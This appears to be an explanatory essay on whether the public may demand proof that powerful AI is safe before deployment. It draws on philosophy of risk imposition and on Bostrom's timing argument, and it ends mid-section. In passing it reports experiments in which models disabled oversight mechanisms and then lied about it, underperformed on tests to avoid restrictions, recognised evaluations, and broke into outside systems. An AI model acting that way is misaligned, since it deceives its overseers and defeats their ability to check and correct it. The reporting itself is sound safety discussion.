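# Whether the public has a right to require that powerful future AI be shown to be safe before deployment

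## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

The right to safety assurance is a proposed right of the public to have the builders of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) show that a system is safe before they deploy it. Deployment includes both releasing a system to the public and using it inside the company that built it. People who assert the right fear that a sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, and that it would harm billions of people who never agreed to the risk. Some critics doubt the danger, while others doubt that anyone can hold a right against a mere risk, or point to the diseases that AI would have cured if it had not been delayed. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have written about the question, and they do not always mean the same thing by "right".

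### The forum proposal and the Blueprint

An early and unusually blunt version of the claim appeared on a personal blog and an online forum, under the title *The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk*. The White House had announced in October 2021 that it would develop a bill of rights for AI, and its science office had floated some candidates, among them a right to know when AI influences a decision about your civil rights and a freedom from AI that nobody has audited for accuracy and bias. The blogger thought these important and still found a hole in the list. None of them dealt with transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, or with the catastrophe it might bring. The blogger's draft of the missing right begins "We have the right to a long-term future of human flourishing" and sets three requirements:

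1. Leading AI safety researchers, working with US regulators, reach a consensus on the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. They also produce a model of an aligned transformative system and outline failsafe modes for all such systems.
2. Developers build their systems to that model.
3. Outside researchers and US regulators audit each system thoroughly, before anyone applies or sells it, to confirm the alignment.

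The blogger acknowledged that the proposal would permanently prohibit the development of transformative AI if researchers never solve alignment, and would delay deployment if the technology arrives before the solution. The post is labeled "highly speculative" and does not define terms such as "consensus". The blogger also worried that a regulator might slow everything down over unwarranted safety concerns, and named the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the example to avoid. Enforcement looked weak too, because the White House had suggested that the government might refuse to buy offending products, a threat unlikely to deter a company that expects transformative AI to make it enormously rich. The blogger believed that most informed observers placed transformative AI more than a decade away, which left time to set up and staff a federal agency, but that premise is now outdated.

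The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, a year after the announcement. None of its five principles is about catastrophe, but the first closely resembles the blogger's third requirement. It begins, "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems". Testing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards should "demonstrate they are safe and effective based on their intended use", and developers should also deal with unsafe outcomes beyond that use. The possible results should include not deploying the system. The principle therefore calls for evidence of safety, some of it before deployment, and not just for good outcomes.

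The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a non-binding white paper that was not a statement of government policy. Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, quoted its disclaimer that it "does not, create any legal right, benefit, or defense" that a person could enforce. Congress never enacted it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 listed the Blueprint among the steps to build on, but President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

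### Why anyone would ask for such a right

People could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, or the AI could cause one itself. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in 2026 that its most capable models could already meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

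The second route is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes three conditions that would all have to hold. First, the system must have the abilities needed to escape human control: planning over long periods, noticing when someone is testing it, concealing what it is doing, and continuing to run when people try to shut it down. Second, it must have a propensity to use those abilities against its operators' wishes, either because somebody instructs it to or because training has left it misaligned, meaning disposed to pursue something other than what they intended. Third, people must have given it access to computers, money or infrastructure that it could use to do damage. Such a system would have reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from getting what it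 is disposed to pursue.

The parts of this story are better supported than the whole. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, judged that existing systems could not yet combine such behaviours into a real loss of control. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed that four of its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, though the company found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond the task.

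*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, instead describes his 25% as the chance that "things go really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. The State of AI, a news site, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade at more than 10% and added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. These figures are personal judgements, because there is no record of past cases from which to compute them.

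Anthropic's prospectus is decent evidence that the company cannot rule the danger out, but it is no evidence for figures of 10% or 25%. Warnings of extinction could be salesmanship, because they imply that the product is powerful. The State of AI fairly replies that such talk had few consequences for Anthropic while it was a private company, but a prospectus is a legal document that its officers and directors sign. Reuters saw a draft in which the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the warning remained in the version that became public on 26 October 2026. In the full sentence, which ABC News reproduces, the company is more guarded than the headlines. It says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose such risks if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Lawyers also list many risk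 factors in a prospectus, because shareholders sue over what a company left out.

Many people reject this account of the risk entirely. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, either because AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Another forum post, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as evidence that specialists tend to overestimate the dangers of their own field and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, offer the most probing version of this doubt. They argue that a probability is trustworthy when it is based on a run of similar past events or a tested theory of how the event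 comes about, and that estimates of extinction by AI have neither. They conclude that the published figures are guesses, too unreliable to justify government restrictions on what people may do.

Dividing Hubinger's figure by a hundred does not answer the objection that it is meaningless, even though the result, one chance in a thousand, would still mean an expected loss of eight million lives among eight billion people. A defender of the right has a better reply, which is that if nobody can estimate the risk, the developer cannot claim to know that it is small. A demand to be shown that the system is safe makes most sense when nobody knows. The sceptic can answer that anyone could then halt anything by imagining a disaster, so whoever makes the demand should first give some evidence of a mechanism. That seems right, and the laboratory results supply some. Whether they supply enough depends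 partly on how to act under scientific uncertainty. The precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious threats before science has settled whether they are real, addresses that question.

### The anatomy of the right

Lawyers and philosophers use "right" for several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. The kind at issue here is a claim-right. A has a claim against B that B do something if, and only if, B owes A a duty to do it. For example, a lender has a claim that the borrower repay. A borrower who defaults wrongs the lender in particular, who may complain, demand payment or forgive the debt. Many duties are not owed to anyone in particular. Perhaps a rich man ought to give to charity, but no particular charity has a claim to his money.

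A right to safety assurance would give each person whom a powerful AI system could harm a claim against its developer. The developer would owe it to each of them not to deploy the system until someone has shown it to be safe. Every term in this definition is open to dispute.

*The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk* deliberately leaves vague who "we", the holders of the right, are, so that a reader can take the word to mean present Americans, present and future Americans, or all present and future humans. A catastrophe would not stop at the US border, so if the right rests on exposure to the risk, a farmer in Bangladesh holds it as fully as a voter in Ohio, though the farmer has no vote in the country whose regulators would do the auditing. People not yet born could hold it only through someone who speaks for them.

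A right also needs a party that owes the corresponding duty. The forum proposal divides the work among researchers, regulators and developers, but its first requirement, that alignment be understood, is hard to treat as a duty because nobody can owe anybody a discovery. Safety researchers who work hard and fail to understand alignment have wronged no one. The requirement makes better sense as a condition on developers, who may not go ahead until that understanding exists. It is then unsurprising that transformative AI might remain forbidden for good, since the condition might never be met. The Blueprint says that people "should be protected" and that systems "should undergo" testing, but it doesn't make any particular party answerable to the person at risk, so it expresses an aspiration rather than a claim against anyone.

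The right to safety assurance differs most from related rights in the duty it imposes, which can be violated when nobody is harmed and fulfilled when somebody is. Suppose a county opens a bridge that no engineer has inspected, and it carries everyone safely for eighty years. If the people who crossed had only a right to be safe, the county fully respected it. If they had a right to safety assurance, the county wronged each of them on every trip, even though the bridge never failed. Now suppose inspectors in the next county examine a bridge by every known method and pass it, but it collapses because of a flaw that no method could have found. That county gave the travellers their assurance, even though they were not safe.

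One reason to care that a bridge was never inspected, even if it stood, is that a driver has to decide whether to cross before he can know how things will turn out. Without an inspection, the county gambled on his safe arrival and happened to win. A critic will say that inspections matter only because they prevent collapses, so the supposed right to one is just a useful policy called a right. The case for a separate right depends on answering this objection.

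"Shown" also raises the question of who has to be satisfied. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Keeping that promise would give the public some protection but not assurance, because the confidence is the company's own and no outsider has to share it. Even the company finds that confidence hard to reach. Its draft prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, conceded that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which significantly limits what the company can learn about their safety.

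The forum proposal puts the audit before "application/commercial use", which could be misread as meaning only before sale. A right that applied only from public release would miss any harm a system did while the company was still using it internally. Anthropic told investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour in this internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into future models.

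A remaining question is how strong the right is. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, philosophers say that anyone who acts against a right infringes it, but violates it only if the act lacks sufficient justification. Joel Feinberg supplied the standard example, in which a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it, because he is justified in breaking in. The owner still has the right, since the hiker owes him for the furniture. By the same reasoning, a developer who released an unproven system to stop a deadly pandemic might infringe everyone's right to assurance without violating it. The forum proposal makes no allowance for such cases, but a defender of the right could add one without giving up the idea.

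A defender cannot easily claim, as the hiker can, that the harm will be repaid. According to the article in Common Dreams, insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and no one could pay for an existential catastrophe. Anthropic gave a similar warning in its prospectus, saying that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident. An infringement that no one could compensate for would need a much stronger justification than the hiker's.

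### Three readings of the claim

People who say the public has a right to have AI shown to be safe may be making any of three claims, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

On the moral reading, each person has a claim against the developer, whether or not any law recognises it. A majority could not vote this claim away, any more than it could vote away my claim not to be poisoned. This is the most ambitious reading, since it implies that the developer wrongs every person at risk.

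On a second reading, the right is the public's collective authority to make the rules. Hohfeld called this kind of right a power, meaning the ability to change what other people may or must do. A town may ban fireworks even if no resident had a moral claim against them beforehand, and it may also choose to allow them. The Common Dreams article largely makes this kind of demand. It objects that the public bears the risk "without ever having been asked", and it calls on Congress to make any share offering by a leading AI developer conditional on a federal licence, with independent evaluation before deployment and an enforceable authority to pause. People can accept this reading without settling the probability of extinction. But a public with the authority to require proof of safety may also waive that requirement, which some defenders of the right would find hard to accept.

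The legal reading concerns what constitutions, treaties, statutes and courts already provide, or could be brought to provide. The forum proposal's author doubted that the US Supreme Court would ever find such a right in the Constitution, and offered the word "right" as "aspirational". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has nonetheless sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Even a victory would not quite establish a right to safety assurance, since a court can hold a company liable for making something dangerous without holding that it had to prove the thing safe first.

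The moral reading runs into trouble soonest, with an activity as ordinary as driving. Every driver puts strangers at some small risk of death. Drivers have to pass a test, but nobody thinks they must prove to each pedestrian that a particular trip will be safe.

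## Does each person have a right not to be put at risk?

Pedestrians tolerate the risk that drivers pose to them, but they would not tolerate every risk. Suppose a man slips into a bedroom where a woman is asleep, loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, he goes home, and she never learns he was there. He has not injured or even frightened her, but he has surely wronged her.

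Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, observes that the act has the usual features of a rights infringement. No amount of amusement could justify it. The sleeper or a passer-by could justifiably have used even extreme force to stop him, and a court could punish him afterwards. Because the gun did not go off, he did not infringe her right not to be harmed by others. This suggests that she also has a right not to be put at risk of harm by others.

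People who want AI shown to be safe before deployment need something like a right not to be put at risk. If people have only a right against harm, nobody has grounds for complaint when a company deploys a system that might have killed everyone but happens not to. Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a research plan on this problem, gives a reason to talk about rights rather than say only that the company acted impermissibly: when people defend themselves or claim compensation, they rely on having had a right.

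### Is a risk already a harm?

The quickest way to explain the sleeper's complaint would be to count the risk itself as a harm, so that the right against harm covers it. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, takes this view, arguing that exposure to risk lowers people's welfare even if the risked outcome never happens. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adapts a case from Finkelstein, in which an airline lets a full aircraft take off with defects that could stop an engine in bad conditions. Steigleder agrees with her that the passengers' increased chance of dying is already a harm to them.

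John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues that putting people at risk reduces their autonomy. He compares a risk to traps hidden in the ground. A walker who never steps in one still has fewer safe paths than she thinks. Steigleder answers that workmen who dig up the pavement also reduce her safe paths, and she has no complaint if they fence off the holes. In his view, she objects to a trap because it is dangerous, and the lost path matters only because of that danger. The case of the sleeper is also a problem for Oberdiek, since it is hard to name any option that the gunman took from a woman who was asleep throughout.

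Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a mere risk cannot interfere with a person's interests in the way that a harm must, though he allows that imposing it may still be wrong. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that it can, given the right understanding of objective probability. His example of pure risk is Beth, who has a heart condition that could kill her under stress, but who never experiences such stress or learns of the condition. Beth may well be worse off than a woman with a sound heart, because her heart really is fragile, whereas the gunman causes no such lasting change in the person he puts at risk.

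Counting risk as a harm also has an odd implication. Suppose two strangers suffer the same gunshot wound, one after a one-in-two chance of being shot and the other after a one-in-four chance. If the risk is a harm on top of the wound, the first stranger is worse off, even though their injuries are identical. Rowe therefore seems to be right about the sleeper, who needs a right that does not depend on harm.

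Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, argues that a stated risk often reflects our ignorance rather than a further fact about the person at risk. If a quarter of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work fall ill, and the illness depends entirely on some feature of the body, then each worker either has the feature or lacks it, and "a 25% risk" describes our ignorance about him. Steigleder points out that some risks don't fit this description, because a toxin may weaken everyone who breathes it. But much of the worry about AI does fit it. A trained model either is or is not disposed to turn on its operators, so a figure of 10% mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the model. If people have a right against that sort of risk, it must be a right about how others may treat them while ignorant of the facts.

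### A right against every risk, or only against large ones

The simplest version of this right, which Smith calls the Risk Thesis, is too broad because it requires that others not subject us to any risk of harm at all. When a man makes toast, there is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that he starts a fire and kills his neighbour, but the neighbour has no right that he refrain. Nearly everything we do puts somebody at some risk, so a right against all risk threatens to forbid nearly everything, which is known as the paralysis problem.

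The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised this question in 1974. It was especially troubling for him because, as Stockholm University explains, he held that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm. He considered letting people run risks and pay for any damage, or banning risky acts, but neither was entirely satisfactory. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he settled on a compromise in which a community may prohibit a risky activity if it compensates the people whom the ban disadvantages. On this view, the public could forbid an unproven AI system but might owe compensation to the company it had stopped.

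Limiting the right to risks above a certain size, which is most people's first thought, faces two objections. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that any such threshold would be vague. Smith's objection is more damaging. If the threshold is one in 500,000, the gunman could put one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, pick a revolver at random and fire it at the sleeper. Her chance of dying would be one in 600,000, which is under the threshold, so he would infringe no right of hers. Yet his act would still have all the marks of an infringement, since his enjoyment would not excuse it and anyone who saw him would be permitted to knock the gun from his hand.

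David McCarthy, a moral philosopher, devised a second case against thresholds. A man wants to get rid of a large quantity of a toxic chemical. He could tip it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then face a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river with a million people downstream, who would each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's right, so as far as rights go, he should choose the river.

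The arithmetic makes that hard to accept. Each person downstream has a 0.999999 chance of escaping harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that all million people escape is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is harmed is about 63% (Smith prints 64%). For the pond, it is 0.1%. Dennis McKerlie concluded more generally that a theory of individual rights will recommend spreading a risk until nobody's share is large enough to complain about. One could instead give the right to the million people as a group, but that abandons the idea that rights belong to individuals.

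A developer might still welcome a threshold, since it would give engineers a target. But a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody would fall below the threshold in the revolver case, so the company could deploy it without infringing anyone's right.

McCarthy returns to the view that people have a right against every risk, and argues that it does not lead to paralysis. On this view, the man with the toaster infringes his neighbour's right, but permissibly, like the hiker who broke into the cabin. Dumping in the river is now worse than dumping in the pond, because it infringes a million rights instead of one. McCarthy measures the strength of each right by the badness of the harm, discounted by its probability, so a chance of one in billions gives the neighbour a very weak claim.

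Critics object that this view devalues rights, because a right is supposed to hold against other people's convenience, and one that gives way to a wish for toast hardly seems to be a right. McCarthy could answer that a tiny risk creates only a tiny claim, which we should expect to lose. I would accept that answer if discounting claims by their risk worked in other cases. But if the gunman picks at random from about 170 million revolvers with one bullet among them, the sleeper's chance of dying falls to one in a billion. Her claim is then as weak as a claim against toast at the same odds, yet the gunman still isn't allowed to fire.

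McCarthy, following a suggestion of Thomson's, says that the gunman intends to impose a risk, whereas the man with the toaster merely foresees one. Smith changes the stories to test this. In one version, the toaster is broken, and a stranger offers the man a slice of toast if he will play the 100,000-revolver game on the sleeper. The man wants only the toast, not to endanger her, yet pulling the trigger is hardly any better than before. In another, a spiteful man makes toast he does not want, purely to put his neighbour at risk of a fire. His motive is nasty, but the neighbour is not permitted to break his fingers to stop him.

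This matters for AI because no developer intends to put humanity at risk. Smith's broken toaster example shows that being willing to run a risk for the sake of something else can be nearly as bad as wanting the harm, so a developer's lack of bad intent doesn't settle the question. The reason for running the risk also matters. Curing cancer is a better reason than making toast, and on McCarthy's theory the benefits of AI could in principle outweigh everyone's claims not to be put at risk.

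The claims would be strong, though, if the probabilities of catastrophe that Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger have given were even roughly correct. At 10%, each person would have as strong a claim as they would against someone who aimed a revolver at them with one of its ten chambers loaded at random and pulled the trigger once.

Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examined two ways to avoid paralysis: limiting the right to risks above a threshold, and permitting some infringements but requiring compensation for them. He concluded that both face serious practical problems, and that paralysis seems to defeat the right unless someone can say where the threshold lies and why. If every infringement required compensation, a man whose toaster posed a tiny fire risk to his neighbours would owe them all compensation each time he used it.

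### Would the harm need explaining?

Smith's own solution keeps the threshold but applies it to how much explanation the harm would need, rather than to how probable the harm is. If the gunman's bullet killed the sleeper, nobody would ask how that could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber of some revolver, and it was as normal for it to be in that one as in any other. Similarly, a particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable and needs no explanation. But if a man's toaster killed his neighbour, everybody would want an explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or a failure to raise the alarm.

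Smith therefore proposes a right that others not act in ways that could harm us without anything abnormal happening. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation, one that goes beyond the action itself. Smith ranks possible situations by how abnormal they are, starting with the most normal at rank zero. If I am harmed in some of the most normal situations in which someone does the act, the harm has an abnormality of zero and the risk to me is as high as it can be. If harm first appears seven ranks above those situations, its abnormality is seven. The right forbids any act for which the abnormality of harm is below a threshold.

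On this measure, the number of revolvers makes no difference, because the sleeper's death is always one of the normal outcomes. Making toast is permitted because the neighbour would die only through a series of coincidences. Smith tentatively connects this difference with responsibility. If faulty wiring helped to kill the neighbour, the man who made the toast would not be fully responsible for the death, whereas the gunman would be fully responsible however many revolvers he had used.

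The river case now depends on details that McCarthy left out. If people drink and swim in the river as usual, and some of them might ordinarily take in a harmful dose, then the polluter infringes the rights of all one million people. But if a high fence and a law against trespass keep people away from the water, anyone harmed would have had to climb the fence, which would call for an explanation, so the dumping may infringe no one's rights. Smith accepts this even if it is more likely than not that some trespasser will be harmed.

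I find that hard to accept. A polluter who expects someone to be poisoned does not seem to have a clear conscience just because he cannot say who will climb the fence or why. Smith replies that no workable individual right will rule out polluting the river in every case, so people who want it always ruled out should base that verdict on something other than individual rights.

Extinction by AI might not need a special explanation. Loss of control takes ability, propensity and access all at once, and a company might let the three come together in the ordinary course of business. A sceptic will say that we would surely ask how the company had let this happen, so a special explanation is obviously needed. But developers sell ability, customers want systems with access to their computers and accounts, and current training methods sometimes leave a model with dispositions that nobody intended.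 If nobody can tell what a particular training run has produced, a misaligned model looks less like an electrical fault and more like the bullet in Russian roulette, which had to be in one of the chambers. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models broke into outside systems during tests, which makes at least part of this story less abnormal than it used to sound.

Smith acknowledges that whether a disaster counts as normal depends heavily on how one describes the act. The same disaster may sound normal if the act is "releasing a model" but like a freak accident if it is "releasing a model behind reliable monitoring." A company could therefore stay under the threshold by writing its safeguards into the description, so somebody has to check that the safeguards work.

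Smith's proposal does have the advantage, for AI, of not requiring a probability of extinction, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue nobody can estimate reliably. An inspector could instead ask what would have to go wrong before the system killed anyone, and whether each of those failures would be surprising.

### Risks that somebody controls

Steigleder begins by noting that people who impose risks have rights too. He proposes two principles. The first is that every person has a right that others not expose her to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. The second is that every person has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A ban on all risky acts would satisfy the first principle but violate the second.

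Steigleder then sorts risks by asking which general rule would do the greater wrong. He permits risks when a general prohibition would unduly restrict the people who act. These include risks of slight or fully repayable damage, such as drinking coffee over a borrowed book that one can afford to replace. They also include risks of killing someone, if the agent can control them well enough to be confident that nothing will happen. He puts careful driving in this second group, though he admits the example is controversial. All other risks are generally prohibited, and anyone who imposes such a risk needs a special justification.

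Steigleder counts risks of catastrophe among the prohibited risks, even when they appear controllable, if the catastrophe would harm a great many people rather than a few. An AI developer therefore could not escape the prohibition by saying that it had the risk under control. It would have to show one of the three special justifications he recognises: the people affected have agreed, someone else's more important right takes priority, or the risk is an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone's rights against greater risks. In the last case, each affected person must end up better protected overall, and society must insure those who are harmed.

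This view fits the fears about AI, but individual rights may not support it. Each person has only one life to lose, and a controllable risk of losing it is no worse for her because her neighbours would die too. If her rights allow others to drive past her at a given level of control, it is not obvious why they would forbid an AI system controlled to the same level. Steigleder gives catastrophic risks "special moral weight", but he does not derive that weight from any one person's claim.

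### Eight billion people and one risk

A household product poses a scattered risk if it has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing each person on Earth, while an AI system poses a shared risk if it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them together.

| Case | People at risk | Chance for each | Chance that anyone comes to harm | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
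| River | 1 million | 1 in a million | about 63% | 1 |
| Household product | 8 billion | 1 in a million | practically 100% | 8,000 |
| AI system | 8 billion | 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

The product would kill about 8,000 people, give or take two or three hundred. The AI system has the same expected number of deaths, but it would kill either nobody or eight billion people.

McCarthy's river was a problem for thresholds because a tiny risk to each person added up to a probable harm to someone. The risk from the AI system doesn't add up in this way, since each person's chance of dying is also the chance that anyone dies. A believer in thresholds can therefore apply one without contradiction. But if the threshold is above one in a million, a company that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone infringes no one's right, and that seems a worse result than the one McCarthy objected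 to.

McCarthy's own theory handles the numbers differently but still misses a difference between the product and the AI system. Both infringe eight billion rights, and each right is equally strong because each person faces the same chance of death. Yet almost everyone would regard human extinction as far worse than 8,000 deaths, and many would regard even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as worse. Individual claims might account for part of this difference. A woman loses more if her children, her friends and everything she worked for perish with her than if only she dies, so her claim against the AI system should be stronger than her claim against the product. The loss of all future generations is harder to account for in this way, because the living do not suffer it.

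The two cases also differ in whether people can learn from early deaths in time to prevent more. A government would withdraw the household product after the first few hundred deaths, and the other 7,000 or so people would live. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to withdraw it, so evidence about such a system can protect people only if it arrives before the harm does.

Nobody could pay compensation after an existential catastrophe. This means that a theory that permits infringing a right only if compensation follows cannot justify imposing such a risk, and that Steigleder's insurance requirement cannot be met.

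Making developers liable for the risk itself, whether or not harm follows, may be a way round this. Handfield and Pisciotta defend this kind of liability, which McCarthy suggested, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* A developer could then pay while everybody is still alive. If a life is valued at $10 million, for illustration, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of death is $10 per person, or $80 billion for all of humanity, which a very rich company might be able to pay. At a risk of 10%, it is $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion, many times all the wealth in the world. So the scheme is workable only if the risk is already tiny, which the company would have to establish first. Even then, some people would rather keep their safety than take the money, and offering to pay them doesn't settle whether the company may proceed without their consent.

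### From a right against risk to a right to evidence

Most of these difficulties concern small risks. A one in ten chance of death would be above any sensible threshold, and a death at those odds would hardly be a freak accident. An AI developer needs to know whether the risk it is imposing is small or large, and often it does not. Steigleder gives an example of acting without that knowledge. Two people enter a room and find a pistol on the table. Neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, one of them aims it at the other and pulls the trigger. Nothing happens, and he takes out the magazine and finds it empty.

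The pistol never had any chance of firing, but the man still wronged his companion, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that it might. What he was permitted to do depended on what he could have known beforehand. Smith similarly prefers to treat the probability of harm as relative to the evidence.

If so, a right against risk includes a right that those who impose the risk have good evidence that it is acceptably low. A company that releases a powerful system without good grounds for thinking it safe is like the man with the pistol, even if the system turns out to be harmless. This also answers the critic who said that inspecting a bridge matters only because it prevents collapses. People who cross an uninspected bridge have a complaint against the county even if the bridge stands, because the county had no good grounds for assuming that it would.

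The critic is right that inspection would be pointless if nobody acted on the results. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, and that a test passes every safe system and catches nine out of ten dangerous ones. Of 1,000 systems, 910 will pass, and ten of those will be dangerous. If a company deploys only the systems that pass, the chance that a deployed system is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but if it deploys all 1,000 anyway, the chance stays at 10%. A right to evidence is therefore worth having only if companies also have a duty not to deploy systems that fail.

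The argument applies only when the danger is realistic. The man's companion could insist that he check the pistol for bullets because it might plausibly have been loaded. Steigleder confines his principles to risks that a reasonable person would have to take seriously, and people who dismiss the danger from AI will say that it isn't such a risk. The experiments in which models disabled oversight and then made false statements about it suggest that it is, at least for systems much more capable than the ones tested. But someone who finds no credible route to catastrophe can accept the argument about the pistol and still reject the demand for proof that AI is safe.

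A more serious gap is that a right to safety assurance requires someone to show evidence of safety, and a right against risk does not. Suppose the man had checked the magazine while his companion was looking out of the window, found it empty, and then pulled the trigger. The joke would have been in poor taste, but he would not have gambled with anyone's life, even though his companion had seen no evidence that she was safe. By the same reasoning, a developer that tests its system thoroughly in private, and rightly concludes that it is safe, has respected everyone's right against risk, because it had evidence of safety and that is all the pistol case required.

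Steigleder holds that it takes more to justify a risky act than to justify forbidding it, because the person who acts decides what happens and everybody else has to live with the decision. If the evidence is doubtful, then, the developer should hold back. This partly supports a public right to require that AI be shown to be safe, but a scrupulous developer could apply the rule in private, without showing anyone the evidence.

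One might instead base a right to proof of safety on enforcement. The sleeper, or a passer-by, may use force against the gunman, but that permission is useless to people who cannot tell whether the gun is loaded. Yet we do not usually make people prove that they are respecting our rights, and I need not open my garage to show my neighbours that I am not building a bomb in it. That presumption of innocence suits ordinary activities, though. Keeping a tiger is not an ordinary activity, so the neighbours of someone who does may ask to see the cage.

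The tiger owner's word is not enough to show that the cage is safe, because he is fond of the tiger and would rather not pay for a stronger lock. His opinion is weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone who gains nothing by it. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release is in a similar position, and it also chooses which tests to run and when to stop looking. A reasonable person would discount its private confidence accordingly. If a right against risk requires good evidence, and private confidence is not good enough, then for a danger this large the developer has to let somebody independent examine what it has.

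This argument extends a right against risk to something close to a right to safety assurance, but it needs an extra premise about interested parties. The premise is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about people and companies, and it might not hold for a developer with nothing to gain. The argument also doesn't give every member of the public a right to be personally convinced, because a competent inspector can examine the cage on behalf of the whole street, including residents who have never heard of the tiger and any who would never believe a cage is strong enough.

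## Can the benefits of AI justify the risk to those who bear it?

Inspecting a powerful AI system could take years, whereas inspecting a tiger's cage takes an afternoon and deprives the neighbors of nothing. During those years, people would die of diseases the system might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If an earlier release would have saved even some of them, a right to safety assurance leads to deaths as well as protecting lives.

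Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets out this objection in detail. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, did much to make the danger a subject of academic research. He argues that humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. The operation may kill the patient, but without it he will die within months. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits AI better than Russian roulette does, because a man who plays Russian roulette would have been fine if he had left the revolver alone. The patient might do best to have the operation now or to wait for a better surgeon, and he can't tell which without working out the odds.

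### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, provided it lowers the risk of extinction. He doesn't claim that only the living matter, and he offers the new analysis as one part of a fuller answer. But defenders of the right cannot dismiss that analysis, because living people are the clearest holders of any right, and on Bostrom's figures many of them would live longer if nobody insisted that AI be shown to be safe before deployment.

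He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would cure ageing, so that everybody's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

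(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The limit depends on the size of the prize. If success only stretched the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97% figure is the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising, not the risk that Bostrom recommends taking. The average can rise even when most people die. For example, a launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 42.

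### How long to wait

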